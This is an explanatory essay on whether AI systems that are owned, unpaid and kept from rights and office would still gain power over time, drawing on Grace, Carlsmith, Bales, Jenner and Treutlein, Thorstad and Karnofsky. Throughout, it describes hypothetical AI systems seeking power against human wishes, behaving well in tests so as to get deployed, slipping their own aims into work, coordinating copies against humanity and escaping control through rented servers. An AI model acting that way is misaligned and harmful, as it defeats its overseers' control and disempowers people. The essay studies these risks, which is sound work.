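# Would AI systems without information, rights or positions of power still gain power over time?

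## The scenario and what it assumes

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to control the future against human wishes, suddenly or over many decades. Researchers usually class it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Much of the discussion concerns systems whose abilities far exceed those of human society. A narrower question is whether AI systems that are only somewhat better than the best people at intellectual work would still gain power over time if people owned them, hired them out and kept them away from positions of authority.

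Katja Grace (2022) described a world of this kind in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The essay, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists gaps in what she took to be the basic argument for existential risk from AI. That argument has three steps. First, if people build superhuman systems, those systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they act to bring about particular outcomes. Second, their goals will probably be very bad by human standards, because developers have no reliable way to give a system good ones. Third, systems with bad goals will take control of the future. This could happen through rapid destruction, for instance if a system improves itself very quickly or designs technology that people cannot resist. It could also happen gradually, with superhuman systems accruing power and resources because their greater intelligence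 lets them obtain both more easily than people can.

The scenario is part of Grace's reply to the last step. After describing each gap, she sketched what the world might look like if that gap mattered, so the scenario illustrates an objection rather than making a forecast. She concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but did not see how one would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) had already divided a similar argument into six premises. The scenario bears most directly on the fifth, that total power-seeking by AI systems will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.

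### The assumptions

Grace used "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Each system in her scenario contributes more to technology than the best human geniuses but less than society as a whole, and too little to improve its own situation much. This limit applies to each system separately. She treated the systems' combined capability as a further empirical question. She thought that systems that together slightly surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems equal to a million present-day civilisations probably could.

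Each system's owner, the person or firm that holds legal title to it, sells its work to many different actors and receives the money. A system that designs a better battery therefore adds the design to a stock of technology that others can use, rather than to a private stock of its own. Grace thought it plausible that the systems would receive no wages, since they presumably would not need them to do the work developers trained them to do.

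In the scenario, the AI systems hold no private fortunes, and without wages they have no obvious way to save. They also do not generally have access to large amounts of technology that others lack. "Generally" is Grace's word, and it leaves room for exceptions. How much an exception would matter depends on the technology, since sole access to a new weapon is worth more than sole access to a new accounting method.

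The remaining assumptions are that the systems lack information, rights and access to positions of power, and that this keeps them from gaining power rapidly. Information includes what people pick up by living in a society, such as habits, customs and the know-how built into a factory whose owner could not write it down. Grace herself supported the assumption about information least. Her best guess was that AI systems would extract information from humanity's stock more easily than people do. Rights include the legal capacity to trade and to take part in politics, which the law reserves for persons. Positions of power are the jobs and offices whose holders other people obey or listen to. "Standing" is a convenient word for everything an actor can do because others allow it, and it covers rights, employment, office, credit and trust.

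These assumptions make up the exclusion scenario. The assumption about capability describes the systems, and developers will make it false if they keep building better ones. The assumptions about proceeds, property and standing describe human practice, which people could change by law, by contract or through inattention.

Grace ended her description by saying that in the long run, as the systems become more powerful, "they might take power if other aspects of the situation don't change". The dispute is over this claim. It assumes that AI systems become more capable than they are at the start of the scenario but are still owned, unpaid and without rights. Two people could agree that the scenario describes the first ten years correctly and still disagree about the next fifty. The essay doesn't say how long the long run is or which changes would be enough to prevent a takeover. One candidate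 is better methods for detecting misconduct by AI systems. Granting them rights would be a different kind of change, because it would end part of the exclusion that the scenario assumes.

### Power, takeover and disempowerment

Carlsmith defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment, such as money, computing capacity, energy, infrastructure, skilled labour and social influence. This definition does not require legal ownership, so a system that could use a data centre's spare capacity for its own ends without the owner's knowledge would have some power.

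The amount of power people hold can grow while their share of it shrinks. Suppose people direct 99 units of resources and AI systems direct 1, and some years later each side directs 198. People now have twice what they had, but their share has fallen from 99% to 50%. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this relative disempowerment and point out that economic growth could mask it. They use "absolute disempowerment" for cases where people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. People's ability to feed themselves depends on the amount of resources they have, but control of the future depends mostly on their share, because rival projects compete for the same resources.

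A gain by AI systems must also be distinguished from a loss by humans. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) does this using two senses of power. Power-to is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, and power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains power-to, and so do the patients, which shows that one party can gain power-to without another losing anything. Illegitimate power-over, however, always involves a loss for someone else. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal, concerns power-to. Bales concludes that a further argument is needed to connect this to human loss, by showing that the systems would either use their power against people or acquire it at people's expense.

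*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control if AI causes enough disruption, even if no AI system gains it. Disempowerment is therefore a broader term than takeover. It means that humans lose effective influence over what happens, whether or not any AI system seeks power. In a takeover, AI systems also end up in control.

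Bales describes three forms that human disempowerment could take:

- **Domination** means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. An example would be a system that forces people to work for its ends and stops them from building a rival system.
- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the capacity to construct flourishing lives. This would happen if AI systems seized nearly all resources and left people too little for food and shelter.
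- **Disenfranchisement** means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People might keep most of Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems controlled the rest of the Milky Way and built a civilisation there in which humans had no say.

These outcomes have different preconditions. An AI system has a reason to dominate people only if it is strong enough to overpower them but weak enough that it still needs their labour or fears their resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. If it does, somewhat superhuman systems could plausibly fall within it. Even then, force might be a poor choice, because people could retaliate with the help of AI systems they still controlled, and a system might gain more from trade. Incapacitation and disenfranchisement depend less on this balance of power. They become more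 likely if some systems have goals so long-term and large-scale that more resources are always useful.

Disenfranchisement is the form that best fits the gradual route. People could remain safe and comfortable but become disenfranchised as AI systems slowly came to direct a larger share of resources, and it might be hard to say in which year this happened.

### Proceeds and exclusive technology in late 2026

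The assumption that proceeds go to human owners held in late 2026, judging by the finances of two leading developers. Both had large sales, though the quality of the figures varies widely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed its figures as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to about $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The firm had 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000, which also fits the assumption that many actors buy the systems' work.

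Press reports conflict on the revenue of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In late September, Madison Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. NDTV Profit, in *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*, later relayed a report by The Guardian that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, roughly the same as in September and almost 20% below its internal target.

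The lower figure is easier to reconcile with OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, which was $10 billion according to an unnamed person cited by Bloomberg (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, published in The Straits Times). An annual rate of $70 billion would mean that September alone brought in nearly $6 billion of that, unless the two reports count different things. OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, according to the Bloomberg report, so comparisons between them are also rough.

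Despite their revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet making a profit from their AI systems. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion and Anthropic had one of $567 million, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic had also committed to about $900.9 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. Much of the money therefore goes to other firms, which supply chips and data centres. Some of it pays for the computing that AI systems run on, but the systems do not own the machines and have no claim on the income.

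Anthropic's prospectus gives an example of this arrangement. In Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Adam Levine of Barron's reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Humans held the votes, and the seven founders jointly own one share that controls 50.1% of them on most shareholder matters.

Exclusive technology is a less clear-cut case. Developers of open models publish the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access. Open models have trailed the best closed ones, so the leading firms have technology that others can rent but not copy. The length of this lag matters to the scenario because it determines how soon anyone can download a comparable model. Firms also keep some models unreleased, for testing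 or internal use, and outsiders cannot even rent those.

Not all of this exclusivity is secure. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers violating its terms of service. Levine, writing in Mint, thought these customers probably included other laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers.

None of this contradicts Grace's assumption, which is about what the AI systems themselves have. Firms hold the closed weights and unreleased models. A system would gain power from its owner's exclusive technology only if it could use that technology for goals the owner does not share.

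### Four views of the long run

Some people think that power comes mainly from having a place in society, so AI systems without one would gain little power however clever they were. Others reply that exclusion only delays a takeover, because the systems' capabilities will keep growing until a lack of rights and money no longer holds them back. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead that humans could remain the legal owners of every system and still lose control of what their economies and governments do. Other scholars think exclusion is itself dangerous, since a system without rights has less to lose, and perhaps more to gain, by taking power.

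## The view that power comes from a place in society

Grace begins her case by comparing two imaginary people, Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, as well as furniture, electronics and information. Intelligence produced most of what Bob enjoys, but very little of it was his own. Most of it came from Alice and everyone who lived between her time and his, who accumulated discoveries by sharing them. Bob can also coordinate with other people far more easily through banks and instant messaging than Alice could through an occasional meeting of several tribes.

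Grace infers that individual intelligence gives its owner very little power without a society to draw on. An AI system that was only as clever as a person, and cut off from society, should do about as well as Alice. To have the power of a modern genius, it would also need the information and standing that the genius gets from other people. A person's power varies enormously with whether others employ, pay, elect or listen to them, and people could decline to give AI systems that standing or the information.

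Research on cultural evolution supports the claim about where human power comes from. Joseph Henrich's lecture *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), which shares its title with his book, uses the example of the Burke and Wills expedition. The explorers were trapped along Cooper's Creek in Australia, where they could not fish or hunt. They lived on fish from local people and a wild plant called nardoo. They had the same kind of brain as the people who fed them but lacked what those people had learned. Grace cites Henrich's book as the standard reference for her claim, though she had not read it.

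Henrich's explanation is that groups have "collective brains", in which know-how builds up over generations, and builds up faster in larger and better-connected populations. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports that he supports this with studies of traditional tools in Polynesia and Oceania. Darwinian Business' *Collective Brains* (2016) explains that a group can also lose know-how if it shrinks or loses contact with others.

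Individual cleverness sometimes even does harm. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* takes an example from Henrich about bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide but becomes edible after thorough soaking and toasting. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years, so a clever newcomer who dropped a step because the food tasted fine would slowly poison herself. An AI system that had read about the method would avoid her mistake, but it would be no better off than she was with a practice that nobody had written down.

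### What extra ability buys

Grace thinks a modern genius is only a little more powerful than Bob, who is less intelligent but lives in the same society. In her account, each worker adds a tiny amount to the common stock of technology and uses wages to buy a small piece of it. Someone twice as able can buy a larger piece, but not technology that is twice as good, because everyone buys from the same stock and one person's contribution to it is close to nothing even when doubled.

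The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. Grace allows that the project might have taken twice as much labour without a few particular people, but she suspects that most of them were managing the project rather than doing science. A somewhat superhuman system might likewise contribute a great deal to one research project. But she argues that expecting it to design better weapons than a project of that size overestimates it by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

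Grace notes an important exception. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, then human society as a whole can't solve it either. The first system that can is only slightly better than the best person, but it is better than all of humanity at that task. The Manhattan Project comparison therefore works better for jobs that many people can divide among themselves than for jobs that depend on one hard idea.

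If power mostly comes from buying into the common stock, owners have little reason to keep what their systems produce to themselves. Grace expects them to sell it, much as a household sells its labour instead of trying to build its own economy. An AI system would then gain power mainly through wages. An unpaid system gains nothing from the sale unless it can slip something that serves its own goals into the work.

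A household sells its labour because the wages buy more than the household could make alone. An unpaid AI system with goals of its own has no such reason to sell, and its work reaches the market because the owner puts it there, which weakens the comparison between the two. Grace's argument explains why owners would not build up private stocks of knowledge, but it doesn't show that a system would also share everything if it had the chance to hold something back. This step of the argument therefore depends on how well owners control the work.

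### Tools, distrust and headroom

Grace gives several other reasons to expect AI systems to have a smaller advantage than their intelligence suggests. One is that agentic systems, which pursue goals by themselves, compete with people who use AI as a tool. An art-making agent released in 2022 would have worked much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in 2022 using the new image generators.

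Grace sees three advantages that agents could keep over people with tools. Developers might be unable to build an equivalent tool without producing an agent. An agent can also fit every step of a job to the final goal, while a tool that does one step has no information about that goal. And an ability inside one's own mind is quicker to use than a separate device. Grace thinks this last advantage matters mostly for brief, unimportant tasks, since a person making a large financial decision has time to fetch a calculator. A smaller gap between agents and people with tools would slow any loss of control and make it easier to offset, for example by subsidising human involvement, though it would not make people better than AI systems.

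Distrust also handicaps AI systems, because employers do not know what a system values or how it will behave in a given case. A system with slightly wrong goals does slightly worse work, and even one with the right goals is risky to hire if nobody can verify those goals. Grace expects employers to prefer people with tools where trust matters, unless the AI system is hugely better.

Evidence on the use of chatbots suggests that this handicap is smaller than Grace supposed, at least for advice. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay by a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which adoption by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also describes how Grok, a chatbot on a social network, called itself "MechaHitler" and briefly went offline. When it returned,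 users went back to asking it factual questions. The group argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, while studies of hospitals and courts look at the most cautious. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision, so this evidence shows that people will take advice from systems they have reason to distrust, not that they will put such systems in charge.

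A third consideration is headroom, or how far performance at a task can rise above the human level. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. Forks are already about as useful as they can be, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but that it varies by task.

This point helps Grace less than the others, because she lists competitive tasks among those with plenty of room for improvement. In a contest, being better stays valuable as long as the opponent keeps fighting, and control of the future is largely a contest over shares. Even if AI systems could not make much better forks, they might still outbid, outargue or outmanoeuvre people. Grace would reply that the other side has AI as well, so superb virtual prosecutors meet superb virtual defence lawyers and "everything is as it was". That balance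 requires the systems on the human side to be working for the humans.

Grace's last comparison is with corporations. Most of the basic argument for AI risk still seems to hold if "corporation" replaces "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual. They also seek power, which causes real problems, but people do not generally think that corporations will end human control of the world. Grace therefore concludes that the argument as stated proves too much.

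Corporations have property, legal rights and large incomes, all of which the exclusion scenario denies to AI, so in one way the comparison overstates the position of AI systems. But corporations are made of people. A board that wanted to disempower humanity would need employees to carry out the plan, and any of them could refuse, leak it or go to the police. Grace mentions this reply and says the argument about AI would then have to state the difference explicitly. That demand is fair and fairly easy to meet, because a firm staffed entirely by AI systems would lack this particular safeguard.

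### Intelligence, income and office among people

Grace doubts that intelligence outweighs other advantages such as money, allies and social standing. She observes that elephants do not rule gnats and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She also reports that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

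That range probably comes from research by Jay Zagorsky of Ohio State University. He used a survey that had interviewed the same group of Americans repeatedly since 1979. They had also taken an aptitude test that researchers often treat as a measure of intelligence. Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) reports that he analysed 7,403 people, then mostly in their forties, and found that each additional IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year. Multiplying those figures by 30 gives the range that Grace quotes. The abstract of Zagorsky's article, *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (2007), gives the lower figure as $234 after controlling for other factors, which would make the bottom of the range about $7,000. The correlation between test score and income was 0.30, according to Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, a textbook figure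 based on the study, so differences in score accounted for about 9% of the variation in income.

Wealth is closer to what matters for power over time, since it is what people have accumulated. Zagorsky found no statistically distinguishable relationship between wealth and IQ. But he compared people in otherwise similar circumstances, so if ability had helped some of them into better circumstances, the comparison would leave out that part of its effect.

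Swedish data cover the highest earners, whom surveys often miss. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, linked wage records for 59,000 men to their cognitive tests from compulsory military service. Average ability rose with wages over most of the range but levelled off above €60,000 a year, at about one standard deviation above the mean, a score that roughly one man in six exceeds. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2% (Linköping University, 2023). Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected family background and early luck to matter more than ability at that level.

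The plateau may be peculiar to Sweden, or to the Swedish data. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, a draft marked "very preliminary", ran a similar analysis in Finland and found no plateau. His strictest sample had 336,000 men, and the link between ability and earnings grew steeper near the top. Terviö could not explain the difference. But even in Finland, men in the top 1% of earnings averaged only about the 80th percentile on the test, so high earners were above average but mostly not exceptional.

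The Swedish result describes how able top earners are, but the dispute about AI is over how much ability raises the chance of reaching the top. Suppose 1,000 people have good ability and 20 have exceptional ability, and that 2% of the first group and 20% of the second reach the top. The top then contains 20 people of good ability and only 4 of exceptional ability, even though exceptional ability made success ten times as likely. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a model by Denrell and Liu (2012) that produces a plateau in much this way when early success makes later success more likely. Terviö instead looked at average earnings at each level of ability and found that they rose with ability throughout the range.

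Political office is a more direct measure of power than income. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses records of more than 200,000 people who stood for Swedish municipal councils or parliament between 1982 and 2010. It also uses military test scores, on a scale from 1 to 9, for men born between 1951 and 1980. The average score was 5.1 for the population, 5.6 for unsuccessful council candidates, 6.0 for elected councillors, 6.4 for mayors and 6.7 for members of parliament. Politicians also outscored their siblings, so family background does not explain the pattern.

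Grace's description of elected representatives as having a "slightly shifted curve" of intelligence understates the difference for Swedish MPs, whose average was 0.84 standard deviations above the population's. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a man two standard deviations above the mean would be about five times as likely to sit in parliament as an average man.

Most very able people nevertheless hold no office. Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with members of other elite occupations in 2011, using the cognitive test and a psychologist's rating of leadership potential:

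| Group (men, Sweden, 2011) | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Chief executives, firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |

Doctors had the highest cognitive scores by a clear margin, while the people who ran large firms or sat in parliament stood out more for leadership. Swedish politics also shows how ability and standing work together. A citizen reaches office by joining a party, which decides who goes on the ballot and in what order. Ability makes a party more likely to choose someone, but able people still have to go through that selection.

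### Beyond the human range

Everyone in these studies had a place in society, which limits what either side of the argument can conclude from them. Even the least able man in the Swedish records could own property, sign a contract and join a political party, so the data can't show how much ability achieves without those rights. The studies suggest that ability and a place in society together achieve more than ability alone, which fits Grace's view, but they include no group with ability alone for comparison.

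The range of human ability is also narrow compared with the range that AI systems might cover. An extra standard deviation of ability might make little difference between two people but a great deal between a person and something much more capable. One might say that humans are so alike that comparing them reveals nothing about intelligence in general. Grace offers chess as a counterexample. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale. That is large compared with the gap between amateur and random play, which she cites as roughly 400 to 2,800 points, though this is a guess. Computers also took decades to cross the human range, from amateur level in the 1950s to world champion level in 1997.

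Chess does show that people can differ greatly in ability at a task, and that such differences can decide the outcome. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 2,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Superior ability is decisive in chess because both sides start with the same pieces and the rules protect neither. It is less decisive in society, where people start with very different resources and someone who is losing can call on others for help. An excluded AI system would start with almost no resources, and the data on people don't show how much ability would make up for that.

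Grace separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to have a greater share of it later. The second is that whoever is more intelligent now will have a greater share of control later, even against someone who starts with more. A slow takeover from the exclusion scenario would require the second claim to be true, because humans start with nearly all the control. Grace knew of no good theoretical reason to believe the second claim, and the first, if anything, favours humans.

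### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position with a different argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that intelligence is poorly defined, especially across species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. In their view, AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, so they ask how technology changes humanity's power. A more capable AI system might simply give more power to the people who use it.

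They also expect AI to do no better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events, and no better at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both skills bear on power, but they argue that chance limits performance in many real-world tasks and that humans are already near that limit.

AI Futures Project answers the point about definitions with a parody by Garfinkel and colleagues (2017), who "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human. Size is hard to define too, since a long thin snake is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, no one can settle whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored that would make poor predictions about Mozart and the shrew.

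The comparison between Mozart and a tree shrew refutes the claim that "more intelligent than humans" means nothing, but it is a weaker argument against the distinction between capability and power. Mozart had much more power than a tree shrew, but he also had teachers, instruments and paying audiences, so the comparison doesn't show how much of his power came from his brain and how much from his society. The gap in ability between them is also far larger than the one in the exclusion scenario, where the AI systems are only somewhat superhuman.

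AI Futures Project has the stronger argument about how much room there is to improve on human performance. It sees no reason why the limit of performance should lie at the human level, or why there should be one human level at all. The best person in a city of a million usually beats the best person in a village of a hundred. In forecasting, researchers identified "superforecasters" who outperformed earlier experts, and later statistical methods for combining many people's forecasts improved on individuals. An observer in 1980 might have mistaken professional pundits for the limit. But those improvements came partly from tools that people used, so they also support Grace's point that human performance keeps improving.

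The two sides partly agree about the near term. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control through methods such as auditing and monitoring AI systems. AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level. It says that control might work indefinitely if systems stayed "minimally-intelligent and unagentic", but doubts that they will.

### A society of AI systems

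Nearly all of Grace's argument concerns single systems. Alice is alone, von Neumann is one recruit among a hundred thousand, and the able worker competes with a whole economy. Grace acknowledges that this does not rule out great power for a large group of AI systems working together. She guesses that AI systems would absorb information more easily than people and coordinate better. In that case, she writes, they are probably in an even stronger position than they would be if individual intelligence were what mattered.

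Cultural evolution can also be used to argue the opposite, that AI systems would gain power without being given a place in society. If humans owe their power to being numerous, well connected and good at learning from one another, AI systems could come to have even more of these advantages. Developers can run many copies of a system, and the copies can exchange messages faster than people can talk. They might also pass on knowledge with fewer errors. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, which simulates the evolution of brains and social learning, identifies accurate transmission as the key to cumulative culture. In simulations that began with widespread social learning, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once accuracy passed about 85%. When most individuals began by learning alone, the threshold was close to 100%. The model is about animals and doesn't directly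 apply to software, but computers can copy files perfectly, while human teachers can't pass on knowledge without errors.

A group of AI systems would still need several things that they lack in the exclusion scenario. They would have to communicate without their owners cutting them off, and keep records from one job to the next. They would also need goals similar enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Systems with different goals might compete with one another, as firms do, and leave people able to decide which side prevailed. The group would also need a way to act on its knowledge, such as the means to build a factory it had planned.

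Much therefore depends on the systems' combined capability and on how much of it they use for their own ends. Grace illustrates this with a world in which AI at first does a tiny fraction of all thinking, mostly on the tasks people intended. Within several decades it does most of the world's thinking, but by then people have long experience of dealing with AI systems that try to grab power. Her long-run optimism thus depends less on any one system being weak than on people learning to contain the systems faster than the systems, taken together, learn to get around the restrictions.

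## The view that exclusion only delays a takeover

Grace asked what AI systems somewhat more capable than the best human could do. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, AI safety researchers Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that this level is only a stage, and that people will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower humanity. By then it would hardly matter whether the systems had ever held money, rights or office. Jenner and Treutlein think a catastrophe would probably follow eventually unless alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, advances a great deal.

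They expect demand for stronger systems to come partly from goals that are hard in themselves, such as preventing all diseases. Competition adds to this demand by making ordinary goals harder. A political party might win an election, without harming anyone, by using an AI system that places advertisements unusually well. Once its opponent has a similar system, winning becomes harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related prediction that states seeking international influence will commission the most powerful systems. An army, unlike a hospital choosing diagnostic software, has to judge whether its systems are good enough by comparing them with its rivals' systems.

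Jenner and Treutlein then argue that a system that reliably achieves something all of humanity cannot must use methods that people haven't found, and that most of those methods include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. Harmless methods may exist too, but developers don't know how to confine a system to them when the task is hard enough. At some point people will give AI systems tasks harder than disempowering humanity, and systems that can do such tasks will be dangerous if their goals are wrong.

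This step treats difficulty as a single scale. Designing a vaccine against every virus might be harder than staging a coup yet require none of the same skills. A system that surpassed humanity only at protein design would have no particular talent for deceiving its owner. The argument is stronger for systems with general abilities, and for tasks such as winning a war, where other people are the obstacle.

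Grace suggested that economic incentives could also push the other way, since nobody profits from a system that produces bad results. Jenner and Treutlein agree that people will mostly not build systems they know to be harmful, but they worry that the usual cycle of building, testing and correcting could fail. People might not notice that results were getting worse, or a method of alignment might work up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly and irreversibly. They call it a potential crux whether the cycle will keep working until AI systems can take over alignment research. They think it will probably fail before then, but they describe some of their reasons as intuitions.

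### Reasons to seek power

The ability to overpower people matters only if AI systems would use it. Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, make plans, and understand how power would affect those plans. Such systems would have a reason to seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. A power-seeking system would also work against the people trying to stop it, which Carlsmith contrasts with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to remove but does not actively resist removal.

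He thinks humans could be at the mercy of AI systems even if no single system ruled the world, just as chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans although no single human rules it. He would consider the human position "tenuous" if most of the most capable systems sought power against human wishes while also driving most scientific and economic growth.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that this reasoning skips some steps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

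- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power.
- Many will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Few people who want some power want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim on the list, but he finds that its defenders mostly support the first.

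Thorstad also doubts that AI systems will have goals bad enough to make them dangerous. A system that values green tea slightly too highly has a wrong goal but isn't dangerous. Many of the well-known failures involve very simple systems, such as an agent that put a bucket over its head because its reward depended on seeing few unwatered tomatoes. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

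That exchange is good evidence that the model understood the objection, but weaker evidence of how a more capable system would act. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals of its own would have a reason to behave well in tests, since good behaviour gets it deployed. Jenner and Treutlein add that even if a system knows what people want, developers still have to make it act on that knowledge. Neither reply shows that any particular system has dangerous goals. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence on power-seeking in 2023 and, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes her, found it hard to be extremely confident either that it poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

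In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, which is lower than his argument might suggest. He reached this figure by multiplying his estimates for the six premises, each conditional on the ones before it: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. The following year he raised the total to more than 10%. The second 40% is the most relevant here. It is his probability that power-seeking by AI systems, having already caused over $1 trillion of damage, would go on to disempower nearly everyone. He therefore considered containment somewhat more likely than not even after very serious failures, though he added that his estimates would be higher for dates later than 2070.

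### A population of copies

Jenner and Treutlein's argument depends on each system becoming more capable. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that systems no more capable than people could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He reasoned that because training an AI system takes far more computation than running it, whoever has the machines to train the first human-level system can run a great many copies of it.

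Karnofsky assumed that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy uses about 3.15 × 10²¹ operations a year, and the number of copies is

10³⁰ ÷ (3.15 × 10²¹) ≈ 320 million, each running for one year.

The copies would be equal in number to roughly 6% of the world's 5 billion or so people of working age. They could earn money to pay for further copies.

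The estimate changes in proportion to its assumptions. If each copy needed ten times as much computation to run, there would be 32 million copies. If training also took only a tenth as much computation, there would be about 3 million, roughly the population of a large city. The calculation also assumes that the machines are available once training ends and that somebody pays to keep them running. A firm that rented its computers and spent its whole budget on training could not run any copies until it found more money.

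*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a critique by a self-described non-specialist, calls Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but expresses doubt that it depends on so many copies. A more important assumption is that the systems would work together against humans. Karnofsky stipulated this because he was asking whether such an attack could succeed, and he left the systems' motives for later. He thought they were reasonably likely to share goals if developers built them in similar ways.

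In the exclusion scenario, 300 million copies doing their owners' work would be a very large workforce but not yet a rival society. Karnofsky himself expected hostile systems to need property that people could not easily shut down, such as servers rented by human allies, and they would already have to break out of the exclusion to get it. His argument therefore does more to show how much could be at stake if exclusion failed than to show whether it would fail.

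### The moving threshold

One commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's response accepted that some sufficiently capable system could take over the world of 2022, but noted that the world will change. People will learn how to control AI systems and may be able to use some systems to keep others in check, so the capability needed for a takeover will rise too. Meanwhile, AI systems might do better by working within a market economy in which people own most of the property.

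The view that exclusion only delays a takeover is right only if the capability of AI systems rises faster than society's defences, and for long enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that overpowering society takes 1,000 times the capability that AI systems can bring to bear today. If their capability doubles every year and the requirement doubles every two years, the systems catch up in about 20 years. If both double every year, the systems never catch up, even though their capability keeps rising.

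The commenter compared AI systems with soldiers. An armed soldier in the ancient world was only slightly stronger than a civilian, and weapons have since made each soldier far more powerful. By Jenner and Treutlein's reasoning, a single soldier should eventually be able to take over the world. But no soldier today can take even a small city alone, because the other soldiers have modern weapons too.

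Even a coup, the closest a few soldiers come to taking a state, requires many others to join in or stand aside. The plotters are breaking their promises to the government, so they have reason to wonder whether their allies will keep promises to them. But the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Coordination is therefore a real obstacle, but it doesn't reliably prevent a takeover, at least when the plotters already have weapons and command troops. The commenter also noted that AI developers who make systems more cooperative might make them easier to work with but also better at conspiring.

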